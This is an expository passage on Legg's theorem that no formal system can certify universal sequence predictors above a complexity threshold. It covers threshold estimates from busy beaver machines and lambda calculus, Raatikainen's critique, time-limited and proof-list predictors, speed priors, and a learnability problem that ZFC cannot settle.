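Above the threshold, a better mathematician or a faster computer can't find a proof in F of "p is in P_n", because none exists. The search in Legg's argument has unlimited time and goes through every proof in F, so it would find any proof that they could. Many other theorems are hard to prove because the shortest proof is long or needs an unusual idea, and in those cases more skill or computing power may help.

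A prover that changes its axioms as it goes along is subject to the same limit if a program determines the changes. Suppose an AI system prints statements of the form "p is in P_n", using any methods its designers like, and all of them are true. The system can then take the place of F in the argument. A short program runs the system until it prints the first such statement for a given n, and the length bound leads to the same contradiction once n is sufficiently larger than the system's length in bits. For a system of a trillion bits that receives no further input, this happens a little above n = one trillion. The system might be able to certify predictors for very large n below this limit, but only because of information already in its trillion bits.

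### What new axioms change

The theorem applies to a fixed F, but mathematicians can add axioms. Suppose someone adds the true statement "exactly h programs of at most 10,000 bits write forever", where h is a specific number. The enlarged system then proves that Legg's predictor with this h is in P_10,000. This predictor is also in P_n for every smaller n, because each C_n contains all the earlier ones.

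Such an axiom is long, since h alone takes about 10,000 bits. If the axiom takes 10,500 bits, then a program that searches the proofs of the enlarged system takes about 15,500 bits instead of 5,000. The unprovability theorem still applies to this system, with a threshold between 10,000 and about 15,600. The axiom has raised m, but its information had to come from outside F.

A wrong value of h could easily go unnoticed. F proves that one of the values it cannot refute is right, so the corresponding predictors form a list that provably contains a member of P_10,000. Any such list has more than 2^4,800 entries, and only one of the values is right. Adding any of the others to F as an axiom gives a consistent system that certifies the corresponding predictor, even though that predictor may hang or keep making mistakes forever.

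Bienvenu and colleagues worked out how much one axiom can add to what PA proves about the complexity of strings. For each n, they take the alphabetically first n-bit string whose complexity is at least n, and add to PA the axiom that its complexity is at least n. PA can then prove every true statement "K(y) > k" for k up to n minus a constant. It can prove no such statement for k above n plus a constant, so an axiom about an n-bit string raises the limit only to about n.

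However, the string has to be the right one. Bienvenu and colleagues also considered choosing axioms at random, by tossing a coin n times, calling the result x, and adding the axiom that the complexity of x is at least n − 1,000. This axiom is false with a probability of less than 2^−1,000, and for large n PA cannot prove it. But it is almost useless for proving anything else. If random axioms of this kind lead to a proof of a statement chosen in advance, such as "p is in P_n" for a particular p, with a probability greater than the accepted risk of a false axiom, then PA could already prove that statement without them.

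The reason is simple for one random axiom. Suppose a statement follows from the axiom for more than a 2^−1,000 share of the possible strings x. PA can prove that the axiom is false for a smaller share than that, so it can also prove that at least one of the axioms implying the statement is true, and therefore that the statement is true. Random axioms probably can make some proofs much shorter, though. Bienvenu and colleagues show that they do unless two classes of computational problems, which most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

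More often, mathematicians extend a system with a short general principle, such as the axiom that PA is consistent. A 300-bit axiom lengthens the search program by only about 300 bits, so it raises the upper limit on m from Legg's argument by about 300. The true value of m may be lower than this limit. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (Raatikainen, 2000) argues, for a related theorem of Chaitin's, that the complexity of the axioms does not determine how much a system can prove.

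Gödel did not think his theorem put any clear mathematical question out of reach. *Forbidden Information*, by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, quotes a passage in which Gödel argued that new axioms "again and again become evident" to people who reflect on the meaning of mathematical concepts, and that a machine cannot imitate this.

Levin disagrees. He measures how much information a source contains about a mathematical sequence by their *mutual information*, the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. Neither computation nor chance can be expected to increase this quantity. Levin proved that any method of settling all n-bit questions of a certain universal kind, consistently with the answers that computation gives, must contain nearly n bits of information about one specific sequence. He also describes an artificial formal system that can be completed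 with 99% probability by choosing one axiom at random from each of a series of pairs, but random choice does not work for PA.

Levin then suggests, without proof, that no physical process can increase the information about a specific mathematical sequence. He calls this the independence postulate. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies it to the sequence that records which statements of arithmetic are true. If n bits are enough to define this sequence and k bits are enough to locate a library, then the library's contents share fewer than k + n bits of information with the sequence, up to a constant. The library may hold millions of theorems of PA, but they add little to this shared information, because a short program can list them all.

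The count h for n = 10,000 also has a short definition, though the number has about 10,000 bits. If Levin's postulate is right, no one will obtain this number from any source that is easy to locate, whether a book, an experiment or a mathematician's intuition, and Gödel's hope that people can keep recognizing new axioms would be false. The postulate is an assumption about the physical world, however.

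## How large the threshold is

After proving the unprovability theorem, Legg writes that for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, the threshold m "would be in the order of 1000" bits. He gives no calculation, but people have since written and measured several of the programs needed for one.

### What a calculation has to count

The repaired proof used a program q that combines the search for a proof of "p is in P_n" with the loop that flips p's guesses. By that proof, m is lower than the first n for which q fits into n bits. The length of q comes from five parts:

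- the axioms and rules of F, with the code that generates texts and checks whether they are valid proofs
- a template for the statement "p is in P_n", which has to describe the reference machine in the language of F, because C_n depends on that machine
- an interpreter that runs p once the search has found it
- the loop that flips p's guesses
- the number n.

The last part costs very little, and nearly everything depends on the proof search.

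Experts' guesses about the program's length have been high. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016), in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, thought that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC might take thousands of lines of C. The mathematician John Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, asked a programmer, Bruce Smith, how long such a program would be for PA. Smith expected a few dozen proof-checking rules of a few lines each, totaling a few thousand bytes (2,000 bytes is 16,000 bits), or perhaps much less with clever compression.

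### Chaitin's measurements

Chaitin wanted exact figures, so he designed his own versions of the programming language LISP and wrote the programs from his proofs in them. In the lecture *Elegant Lisp Programs*, Chaitin (1996) calls a LISP expression elegant if no smaller expression has the same value. His program wraps 410 characters of code around a formal system that is also written in LISP. The code calculates the size of the whole program by adding 410 to the size of the formal system. It then runs the formal system until the system proves that some expression larger than the whole program is elegant, and returns that expression's value. This leads to the same kind of contradiction as in Chaitin's theorem, so a sound system of N characters cannot prove that any expression of more than N + 410 characters is elegant.

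At 8 bits per character, the 410 characters take up 3,280 bits. Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* (1995) gives a limit of N + 4,696 bits for a related theorem about a machine that reads binary programs, and Baez cites a later version with a limit of N + 2,359 bits.

These figures don't specify N, the length of the formal system including its proof checker, because Chaitin treats the formal system as a black box that outputs theorems. The remaining code is already two to five times as long as Legg's estimate for everything, partly because this LISP is wordy. In the 1995 version, Chaitin's program for printing a given string takes 1,152 bits in addition to the string and a description of its length.

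### The record for set theory

A different contest has produced complete proof-searching programs for set theory. Its contestants write *Turing machines*, very simple computers that move along a tape of 0s and 1s. A machine with n states has two rules for each state, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. The contest is to find the smallest machine that never stops, although ZFC cannot prove this. (It grew out of work on the busy beaver function BB(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, if it starts on a tape of 0s and does stop.)

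To convert states into bits, Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, counts what each rule has to specify. One bit gives the symbol to write, another gives the direction to move, and ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ bits name the next state or tell the machine to stop. The whole table therefore takes

n × 2 × (2 + ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉) bits.

The table below applies this formula to the main records listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

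| Date | Found by | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | 7,910 | 237,300 |
| May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 748 | 17,952 |
| August 2025 | Andrew Wade | 432 | 9,504 |
| 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | 335 | 7,370 |
| 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | 254 | 5,080 |
| 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | 230 | 4,600 |
| 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 215 | 4,300 |

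The 7,910-state machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs rather than searching for proofs, so we can learn little from its size about the length of a proof search. The statement is by the logician Harvey Friedman, who says that ZFC cannot settle it but has not published a full proof. O'Rear's machine searches for proofs and stops if it finds a contradiction. In an exchange of notes about these results, the researchers Ligocki and House say that the later machines up to Wade's are all based on O'Rear's. BusyBeaverWiki likewise describes the current 215-state machine as going through all proofs in set theory and stopping at a proof of 0 = 1.

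Ligocki warned that the machines with 432 or more states could contain small bugs, because nobody had formally verified them. The three latest machines come with proofs written for the proof checker Rocq with the help of AI models.

Tromp's formula also counts unnecessary information. The names of the states are arbitrary, so the same 215-state machine can be written as 214! different tables, one for each way of naming the states other than the starting state. A numbering that lists each machine only once saves log₂(214!) bits, or about 1,350, which reduces the 215-state machine from 4,300 bits to about 2,950. The same method reduces the 230-state machine from 4,600 bits to about 3,100.

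Legg's program q would have to do more than these machines. It needs the template for "p is in P_n", the interpreter and the flipping loop, whereas recognizing "0 = 1" is easy.

Wade's machine is smaller because it leaves out two of the axioms of ZFC, choice and regularity. House explains that this is harmless because any proof of a contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one that doesn't use them. The same translations leave statements about whole numbers unchanged, and "p is in P_n" is such a statement once programs are coded as numbers, so q could leave them out too. But a search for a contradiction can use any system that is consistent exactly when ZFC is, while q can't use one that proves different things about predictors.

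For set theory and programs written as Turing machines, the proof search takes about 3,000 to 4,300 bits, and q would be somewhat longer. BusyBeaverWiki lists no machine that does everything q does.

### A more compact language

Turing machines are awkward to program, and other simple languages need fewer bits. One is Tromp's *binary lambda calculus*, based on Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, in which programs only define functions and apply them to one another. The binary version encodes a function definition as 00, an application as 01, and a variable as a row of 1s followed by a 0. The number 2 takes 16 bits, and an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, according to Justine (2022).

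This language also has a program that searches for proofs to produce an enormous number. According to Googology Wiki, Ralph Loader's original contains a parser, a type-checker, an interpreter and a proof search for the Calculus of Constructions, a formal system in which programs and proofs have the same form. The program collects everything the system can prove within a certain number of steps, encodes the results as one number, and uses that number to set the limit for the next round.

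In Tromp's comparison, Loader's number takes 1,850 bits in binary lambda calculus and 1,015 states, or 24,360 bits, as a Turing machine. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* now gives 1,797 bits for the lambda version. The thirteenfold difference exaggerates the disadvantage of Turing machines, because this one contains an interpreter for lambda calculus. Contestants also have not shortened it as persistently as they have the machines for set theory.

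The 1,797 bits include some code that q would not need, such as the repeated rounds, but q would also need the axioms of arithmetic, the template and the 232-bit interpreter. A total of 2,000 to 3,000 bits seems plausible for a formal system of this kind. This is two or three times Legg's figure, so his order of magnitude was about right.

### How low the threshold could be

These programs give only upper bounds on m. The true threshold may be much lower, because F may fail for other reasons to certify any member of P_n, even when n is far too small for q to fit into n bits. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) makes this point about Chaitin's theorem, whose proof gives a constant that works but need not be the smallest. He also argues that no general method can find the smallest.

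The threshold also has a lower bound. If F can prove, for every program of at most n bits, whether the program writes forever, then F can prove the correct value of the count h and so certifies Legg's predictor for that n. The threshold can therefore lie below n only if F cannot settle whether some program of at most n bits writes forever.

It is not known how short such a program can be. For the simpler problem of which Turing machines halt, ZFC can settle every machine with up to five states, and the smallest machine it cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. In a 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that ZFC cannot settle some machine with 20 states, and that PA cannot settle some machine with 10. By Tromp's formula, these machines would take 280 and 120 bits. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he later considered lowering the ZFC figure to 7, 8 or 9 states, which would be at most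 108 bits.

However, a single program that F cannot settle is not enough to prevent a certificate. Raatikainen overlooks this for Chaitin's theorem when he writes that the constant is determined by the shortest program that never stops but that F cannot prove never stops. Suppose a program searches PA's proofs for a contradiction and prints 0 if it finds one. PA cannot prove that this program never stops, but it can prove that the program never prints 17, so the program doesn't block a proof that 17 is complex. A follow-up paper, *Kolmogorov complexity and characteristic constants of formal theories of arithmetic* (2011), treats Chaitin's constant and Raatikainen's as two separate quantities.

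Goodstein's function grows rapidly and has a value for every whole number, although Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that it does. According to Tromp, 111 bits are enough to match its growth in binary lambda calculus. A slightly longer program could compute the values one after another and write a 1 after each. This program would write forever, but PA cannot prove that either. Since it never writes anything except 1s, a predictor can use a simpler program for 111… instead. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so the program does not stop PA from certifying a predictor.

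The threshold for ZFC could therefore be anywhere from a few thousand bits down to about a hundred, or fewer. A lower threshold would make Legg's theorem stronger, because the theorem would apply to simpler sets of sequences.

### Raatikainen's critique

Chaitin took the constant in his theorem to reflect how much information the axioms contain. He wrote that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. Raatikainen argues that the constant depends on how one codes programs and measures neither the strength of a formal system nor the complexity of its axioms.

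He shows that for any formal system, one numbering of programs makes the constant zero and another makes it arbitrarily large. Both methods also work for Legg's threshold.

Changing how an ordinary reference machine reads the first bit can make the threshold for ZFC zero. If the first bit is 1, the new machine runs the rest as an ordinary program, so ordinary programs become just one bit longer. If the first bit is 0, the machine runs q, which is built into the hardware, for n = 1. The statements that q looks for have to refer to this new machine, and a standard theorem by Stephen Kleene makes such self-reference possible. If ZFC certified some predictor for n = 1, this one-bit program would write a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. So if ZFC is consistent, it certifies no predictor for n = 1 or any larger n, and neither does any weaker system.

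The threshold is large on a machine that runs a program only if a million 0s come before it. No sequence has a complexity below a million on this machine, so C_n is empty for every n below a million. Every predictor therefore belongs to P_n for these n, and even a weak system can prove this.

Raatikainen also gives examples that don't depend on strange codings. Robinson arithmetic is a very weak system that lacks induction, while second-order arithmetic is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Suppose second-order arithmetic has the higher constant. Only finitely many programs lie below that constant, and second-order arithmetic proves that some of them never stop. If we add these facts to Robinson arithmetic as axioms, its constant rises to match that of second-order arithmetic, but it still proves hardly any mathematics. A high constant therefore does not require a strong system.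 He also claims that one more axiom of this kind, about the first program that second-order arithmetic cannot settle, would raise the constant above that of second-order arithmetic, but this relies on his mistaken account of what determines the constant.

The machines for different theories support his view. In February 2026, House replaced the set-theoretic axioms in Wade's 432-state machine with a single scheme that is enough for PA, which reduced it to 372 states. That month he also extended Wade's machine with the axiom of choice and a statement equivalent to the existence of certain very large infinite numbers, which brought it to 493 states. The three theories differ enormously in strength, but each stronger theory adds only about 60 states. Since October, the smallest machine on record for PA has been the 215-state machine for set theory, because PA cannot prove that set theory is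 consistent either.

### Replies, and what "modest" can mean

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose these machines except to win the argument. Raatikainen grants that his codings are bizarre, but he denies that any coding is the natural one and points out that even changing the order in which a machine's instructions are numbered may change the constant radically. Tromp, discussing the same problem in contests about large numbers, calls it cheating to design a language to get a desired result, and says that people can recognize such cheating afterwards but can't define it formally. Turing machines and the lambda calculus date from around the 1930s, long before anyone asked about thresholds for predictors, so neither was designed to produce a particular threshold.

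The difference between two machines' thresholds is also limited by how many bits each needs to simulate the other. Suppose machine A can simulate machine B using a 500-bit interpreter. Any sequence that an n-bit program produces on B can then be produced on A by a program of at most n + 500 bits. If F certifies a predictor for n + 500 on A, it can therefore certify the same predictor for n on B, so A's threshold is at most 500 bits higher than B's. If two machines can each simulate the other with a few hundred bits, their thresholds differ by at most a few hundred bits. The two trick machines are consistent with this limit. An ordinary machine needs thousands of bits to simulate the first, because the interpreter has to contain q, and the second needs a million extra bits to simulate an ordinary machine.

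The 2011 follow-up paper restores some connection between a theory's strength and its constant. If one theory proves that some program never stops and another cannot, then there is a machine on which the first theory has the higher constant. The converse also holds. But on an ordinary machine, the two constants may be equal.

Raatikainen's critique therefore rules out reading m as a measure of how powerful mathematics is, or as a fixed number like π. Legg's theorem does not depend on either reading, and Legg himself says that m varies with the formal system and the reference machine. His argument works if the threshold is small on ordinary machines, and the measured programs support this much better than his unexplained figure does. The table of the 215-state machine takes 4,300 bits, which fit into 538 bytes. By comparison, Baez mentions a 2009 animation of an alien planet whose program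 takes up just under 4 kilobytes, or about 32,000 bits, not counting the parts of Windows that it uses.

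## Which sequences cause the difficulty, and what can be proved without them

In Legg's argument, a predictor in P_n has to learn every simple sequence, even though a learner that failed only on sequences nobody ever meets would be general enough for most purposes. Legg also found that the sequences that cause the difficulty take an enormous time to compute, and much of the difficulty disappears without them.

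### A time limit for the sequences

Lemma 6.2 in Legg's 2006 paper is about sequences for which some program writes the first k symbols in fewer than 2^k steps, for every k beyond some point. This limit allows about 10^30 steps for the first 100 symbols, far more than programs for the binary digits of π need.

One short, fixed predictor learns all of these sequences. Given k symbols of data, it does the following:

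1. Run every program of at most k bits for 2^(k+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs that have written at least k + 1 symbols and whose first k symbols match the data.
3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order, with shorter programs first, and output its symbol number k + 1. If no program remains, output 1.

With four symbols of data, the predictor runs 31 programs for 32 steps each. If the shortest program for 010101… has 20 bits, the predictor first runs it when 20 symbols have arrived.

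The mistakes stop because only finitely many programs come before one that writes the true sequence on time in the order. Any earlier program that writes a wrong symbol drops out once the data reach that symbol, and any that stops writing drops out once the data are longer than its output. Any others write the true sequence, so their guesses are right whenever the predictor uses them.

Legg's predictor for C_n had to store the count h to determine how long to wait for slow programs. Here the time limit sets the wait, so a program that hangs wastes 2^(k+1) steps but never blocks an answer. The predictor therefore has a fixed length, perhaps a few hundred bits, regardless of the complexity of the sequences.

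In his thesis, Legg notes that any growing computable function, such as 2^(2^k), could also replace 2^k. The predictor then has to contain a program for that function, but that program is usually short.

### How slow the hard sequences are

Every computable sequence can be generated within some computable time limit, because the running time of its own program is such a limit. Hard sequences are hard because every such limit takes many bits to describe. Suppose no predictor shorter than 1,000 bits learns a certain sequence, and the time-limit predictor takes 200 bits apart from its limit. Then no program generates the sequence within a time limit that can be described in fewer than 800 bits, since otherwise the time-limit predictor would learn the sequence with fewer than 1,000 bits in total.

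That allows very fast-growing limits. For example, Goodstein's function outgrows every function that PA can prove is defined for all inputs, yet a program of 111 bits in binary lambda calculus, far fewer than 800, matches its growth. On a machine for that language, every program for the hard sequence repeatedly exceeds this limit. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute".

Legg also proved that for each n there is a single sequence, with a complexity of little more than n bits, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He constructs it using a predictor that copies the predictions of others. This predictor stores the number of programs shorter than n bits that are genuine predictors. Given k symbols, it runs all programs shorter than n bits on every string of up to k symbols, until the stored number of them have produced an output for every string. It then makes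 the same prediction as whichever of these has made the fewest mistakes so far.

The combined predictor is wrong about every symbol of its diagonal sequence, so in each round the predictor with the best record makes another mistake. Because there are only finitely many predictors to follow, every one of them makes infinitely many mistakes. The sequence is slow to compute because each new symbol can be computed only after the slowest of the genuine predictors has finished.

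A general learner may never need to predict such a sequence. Recorded data come from a process that produced them in the time available. If a computer can simulate that process with at most exponential slowdown, the sequence stays within the limit in Lemma 6.2. Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate whether nature is computable at all, but Legg's theorems cover only computable sequences.

### A proof for every n

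PA can prove that the time-limit predictor works. The predictor always produces a prediction, because it runs finitely many programs for a fixed number of steps. The reasoning about earlier programs needs only ordinary induction. A single proof covers all the sequences that can be computed within the time limit, whatever their complexity.

The unprovability theorem shows that, for n = 10,000, F certifies no predictor for all of C_n. But F does certify a predictor of a few hundred bits for the members of C_n that some program of at most n bits writes on time. The predictor can also have n built in, so that it runs only programs of at most n bits. With the encoding used earlier, this adds 28 bits for n = 10,000, and PA can again prove that the predictor works.

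Whether PA can prove that a predictor always answers depends on the predictor's limit. PA can prove that 2^k or 2^(2^k) has a value for every k. It cannot prove this for Goodstein's function, so it also cannot prove that a predictor with that limit always answers. ZFC can prove both.

### Long or slow

Legg says the length bound still holds if running time counts as part of complexity, because flipping one symbol takes very little time. A predictor of a few hundred bits that learns time-limited sequences of any complexity may seem to contradict the bound, especially given this claim.

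Suppose a predictor stays well within the limit of 2^k steps for a guess from k symbols. A loop that flips its guesses adds c bits and little time, so the resulting diagonal sequence can also be computed within the limit. If the predictor has at most n − c bits, a program of at most n bits can write this sequence on time, and the predictor is always wrong on it. A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can write within the limit must therefore either be longer than n − c bits or fail to stay well within the limit. The time-limit predictor is short but takes about 4^(k+1) steps, which exceeds the limit. Its diagonal sequence takes about as long to compute, so that sequence is outside the class.

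So the remaining bound is on length and time together, and it still applies to every predictor that people could use. Suppose a predictor has 10,000 bits and takes at most a second per guess. With the illustrative loop of 100 bits, a program of 10,100 bits can write the predictor's diagonal sequence at about one symbol per second. The predictor's failure on this sequence can be shown without mathematical logic, and a faster computer doesn't remove it.

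However, the contradiction in the unprovability theorem disappears. The search through F's proofs still gives a short program that makes the same guesses as p, but this program has to run p, so it is no faster than p. If p is slow enough, the program can be short without causing a contradiction.

F can certify slow learners for the time-limited class, but for large n a sound F cannot certify fast ones, even very long ones. It cannot prove of any predictor that it both learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits writes on time and runs well within the time limit itself. If it could, a short program could search for the first such proof and then output the opposite of each guess the predictor makes. The search takes a long time, but it happens only once, and a limit that keeps growing eventually makes up for the delay. The resulting sequence would therefore belong to the class, so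 the predictor would have to learn it, but the predictor would get every symbol wrong.

### A predictor built from the proofs of F

Instead of fixing a time limit, a predictor can use F to decide which programs are safe to wait for. Given k symbols, it does the following:

1. Go through the first k proofs of F and list every program that one of them proves to write forever, in the order of the proofs.
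2. Run each program on the list until it has written k + 1 symbols.
3. Take the first program on the list whose first k symbols match the data, and output its symbol number k + 1. If there is none, output 0.

If F is sound, every program on the list writes forever, so the predictor never hangs. It learns a sequence if F proves that at least one of the sequence's programs writes forever. Once that proof is among the first k, only finitely many programs come earlier on the list, and each either writes the same sequence or eventually fails to match the data.

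This proof-list predictor is about as long as a description of F with its proof checker, or a little over 5,000 bits with the figures used earlier. It learns every sequence that a time-limit predictor learns, as long as F proves that the limit always has a value. This is because any program that keeps to such a limit can be changed to write 0s forever if it ever misses a deadline. (If the original program starts late, a fixed allowance can be added to every deadline.) F can prove that the changed program writes forever, and the program still writes the original sequence because it never misses a deadline.

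If the proof-list predictor fails on a sequence, then for any program that generates the sequence, F cannot prove that the program writes forever. The predictor's own diagonal sequence is an example. If F could prove that a program for this sequence writes forever, the predictor would learn the sequence, but the sequence is constructed so that the predictor fails on it.

F also cannot prove that the predictor always answers. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that a program which hangs immediately writes forever, and a predictor built from that system would hang waiting for the program's output. So if F proved that the predictor never hangs, it would in effect prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

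A system slightly stronger than F can prove that the predictor always answers and that it learns everything described above. This system is F plus the axiom "every program that F proves to write forever does write forever". The axiom is short, and anyone who trusts F will accept it. By contrast, the axiom needed to certify Legg's predictor for C_10,000 has to contain a number of about 10,000 bits that nobody knows how to obtain.

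| Predictor | What it has to contain | What it is sure to learn | Where its success is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's predictor for C_n | the count h, about n bits | every sequence in C_n | not in F, once n is above the threshold |
| Time-limit predictor | a rule for the limit | every sequence that keeps to the limit | in F, if F proves that the limit always has a value |
| Proof-list predictor | the axioms and rules of F | every sequence with a program that F proves to write forever | in F plus one short axiom |

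In 1967 Gold described the method of going through a list of candidates and following the first one that fits the data, under the name identification by enumeration. The obstacle for a universal predictor is that no program can list exactly the candidates that never hang. Sterkenburg gives the standard proof for functions on the whole numbers: if a program could list exactly the total ones, adding 1 to the value of function number i at i would give a total function that is not on the list. The proofs of F provide a list that omits some of the candidates that never hang but includes none that hang. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, also relies on a search through proofs, which Legg says limits the size and running time of the algorithm.

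So a predictor can be general in a strong sense without belonging to P_n for large n. The proof-list predictor for ZFC, for example, would learn every sequence generated by a program whose output we can prove infinite using ordinary mathematics.

### The price in time and mistakes

These predictors are too slow to be useful in practice. On a machine that carries out 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, the time-limit predictor would need about five seconds for a guess from 30 symbols, eight weeks for one from 40, and 160,000 years for one from 50. Legg makes a similar point about AIXItl, which can run on a computer in principle but requires "impossibly vast computational resources".

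They may also learn very slowly. If the right program has 20 bits, up to two million programs may come before it in the order, and each can cause a mistake before the data eliminate it. A weighted vote among all the programs, as in Solomonoff's method, makes at most 20 mistakes. Both results are equally good under the definition of learning used so far.

Legg and colleagues compare the two approaches for hypotheses that give probabilities. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, a learner that averages over all hypotheses has an expected total error of at most ln(1/w). For a learner that always follows the hypothesis with the highest current weight, the limit is 21/w. With w = 2^−20, the limits are about 14 and 22 million. The larger limit is often far too pessimistic, but in some cases the error does grow in proportion to 1/w. A learner that picks a hypothesis at random, according to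 the current weights, often does better than one that always follows the highest-weighted hypothesis. The guarantees for all three learners require the true hypothesis to be among those considered, and Legg and colleagues warn that the learners can fail badly when it isn't.

### Guarantees that cover speed

Research on prediction with expert advice compares a combined forecast with those of a pool of forecasters, called experts, without assuming that any of them is correct. A common way to score a forecast is by its loss, which is −log₂ p bits if the forecast gave probability p to the symbol that occurred. The loss is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for one quarter.

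Suppose the pool has 1,024 experts with equal starting weights. The combined forecast gives the whole data sequence a probability equal to the weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, which is at least 1/1,024 of the probability given by any single expert. Its total log loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives the sequence, is therefore at most 10 bits more than the best expert's, for any sequence of any length. In Sterkenburg's general bound for mixtures, −log₂ of the expert's starting weight replaces the 10.

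PA can prove this guarantee when the experts are ordinary programs that are known to answer. The guarantee is relative to the experts' performance, so if all 1,024 fail on a sequence, the combined forecast may fail too. The diagonal argument shows that it must fail on some sequence. Legg and colleagues add that the algorithms usually studied in this field pick an expert at random according to past performance and don't estimate probabilities, and that learning the probabilities often gives better results in practice.

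Context tree weighting, published in 1995, applies the same idea to a large pool of models. In each model, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and how many of them matter can vary with what those symbols are. If a model can use at most five past symbols, there are 458,330 ways to choose which contexts it distinguishes. The method averages over all the resulting models, but it updates only six records for each new symbol because the models share parts.

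Its proven performance is strong for random data of this type. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) points out that the class is small for sequences without randomness. If the last five binary symbols determine the next one, the sequence must soon start repeating, because there are only 32 possible contexts.

### Speed priors

A speed prior, which weights programs by both their length and their running time, comes closer to Solomonoff's generality. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) introduced a variant and proved how well both versions predict. In the variant, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to write the data gets a weight of 2^−ℓ divided by t.

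Suppose a 100-bit program writes the first k symbols of a sequence in k² steps. After a million symbols, its weight is 2^−100 divided by 10^12, or about 2^−140. By the same halving argument as for Solomonoff's method, the variant makes at most about 140 mistakes, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's. On any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of k), the variant's number of mistakes grows no faster than log k. If the data are random but a program can estimate their probabilities in polynomial time, the variant loses at most about √(k log k) more than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

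These predictors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but slow. Filan and colleagues give an algorithm for Schmidhuber's version that takes exponential time, and one for their variant that takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^k). They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either of them closely. Their proof uses the diagonal sequence again. If such an algorithm existed, its diagonal sequence would be computable in polynomial time. Speed priors predict such sequences well, so the algorithm would make few mistakes on it, but by construction it makes a mistake every time.

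The worst case need not arise, though. Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time on a sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, while the variant takes exponential time. But nobody has shown that Schmidhuber's version predicts random data well, and Filan and colleagues suspect that their result does not extend to it.

In 1989 Vladimir Vovk found a method that always runs in polynomial time. Its user has to choose a time limit in advance, which a speed prior does not require, and the method fails for some longer polynomial limits.

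### A learning question that set theory cannot settle

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) provides another well-known link between learning and unprovable statements. It describes a learning problem for which ZFC can prove neither that a successful learner exists nor that none does. The work appeared in 2019 as *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*.

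In this problem, a learner sees a sample of points drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know the probabilities, only that they are concentrated on a finite or countable set of points (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). From the sample, the learner must name a finite set of points that captures nearly all of the probability. The sample size must be fixed in advance and work for every such choice of probabilities.

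The problem is easy for whole numbers. The learner names every number up to the largest one in the sample. After 99 draws, the next draw has at most a 1% chance of exceeding all the earlier ones, so on average the learner's set misses at most 1% of the probability. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, compares this to how the Allies in the Second World War could estimate German tank production from the highest serial number on a captured tank.

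The interval has far more points than there are whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which ZFC can neither prove nor refute, says that there is no size of infinity between the two. If the hypothesis is true, one can order the points of the interval so that each has only countably many before it, and then number each point's predecessors. The learner takes the sample point that comes last in the order, looks up the numbers of the other sample points among its predecessors, and names that point and all its predecessors up to the highest of these numbers. This set is finite, contains the whole sample, and is determined by just two of the sample points. With 199 draws, the learner again misses at most 1% on average.

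If the interval is somewhat larger, a similar learner needs three points, or four, and so on. If it is larger than all of these sizes, no learner works. ZFC leaves both possibilities open. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no quantity that depends only on finite patterns can determine which problems of this general type are learnable. Learning theory has such a quantity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, for the simpler task of sorting examples into two classes.

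How much this matters in practice is disputed. Ben-David and colleagues write that the case "may not arise in practical ML applications", but think it matters because it shows that the basic definitions of learnability depend on set theory. Taylor thinks the result is less powerful than it first appears. The axiom of choice guarantees that the order of the points exists but gives no way to compute it, so the learner is a mathematical function and not an algorithm. He also finds it odd that the set-up treats the points as unrelated, even when they lie close together. The problem never comes up on a computer, because points stored as finite strings are countable and the easy learner works.

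Legg's theorem is different in almost every respect. His predictors are programs, and F can prove that they exist, but not which programs they are. The continuum hypothesis makes no difference here either, because "p is in P_n" is a statement about whole numbers, and adding the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC proves no new statements of that kind. In both results, though, the difficulty comes from requiring success on a class so wide that it contains cases no computer could ever present.

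### Sequences with limited resources

In 2006, Legg was not much impressed by his own time-limit predictor. He wrote that prediction in the limit becomes "trivial" if one limits the time for computing the sequences but not the time for predicting them. He therefore suggested restricting the predictors as well, and perhaps considering how fast they learn, although this would make the analysis much harder.

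Two years later, near the end of his thesis, Legg advised against trying to predict all computable sequences, or even all those below a moderate complexity. Weak limits on computing time already remove many of the theoretical problems, he said, so the aim should be to efficiently predict sequences that can be computed with limited resources. He did not know how best to describe such sequences. He thought a breakthrough might well come from someone first finding an elegant and powerful algorithm, whose structure would then define a suitable measure of complexity.

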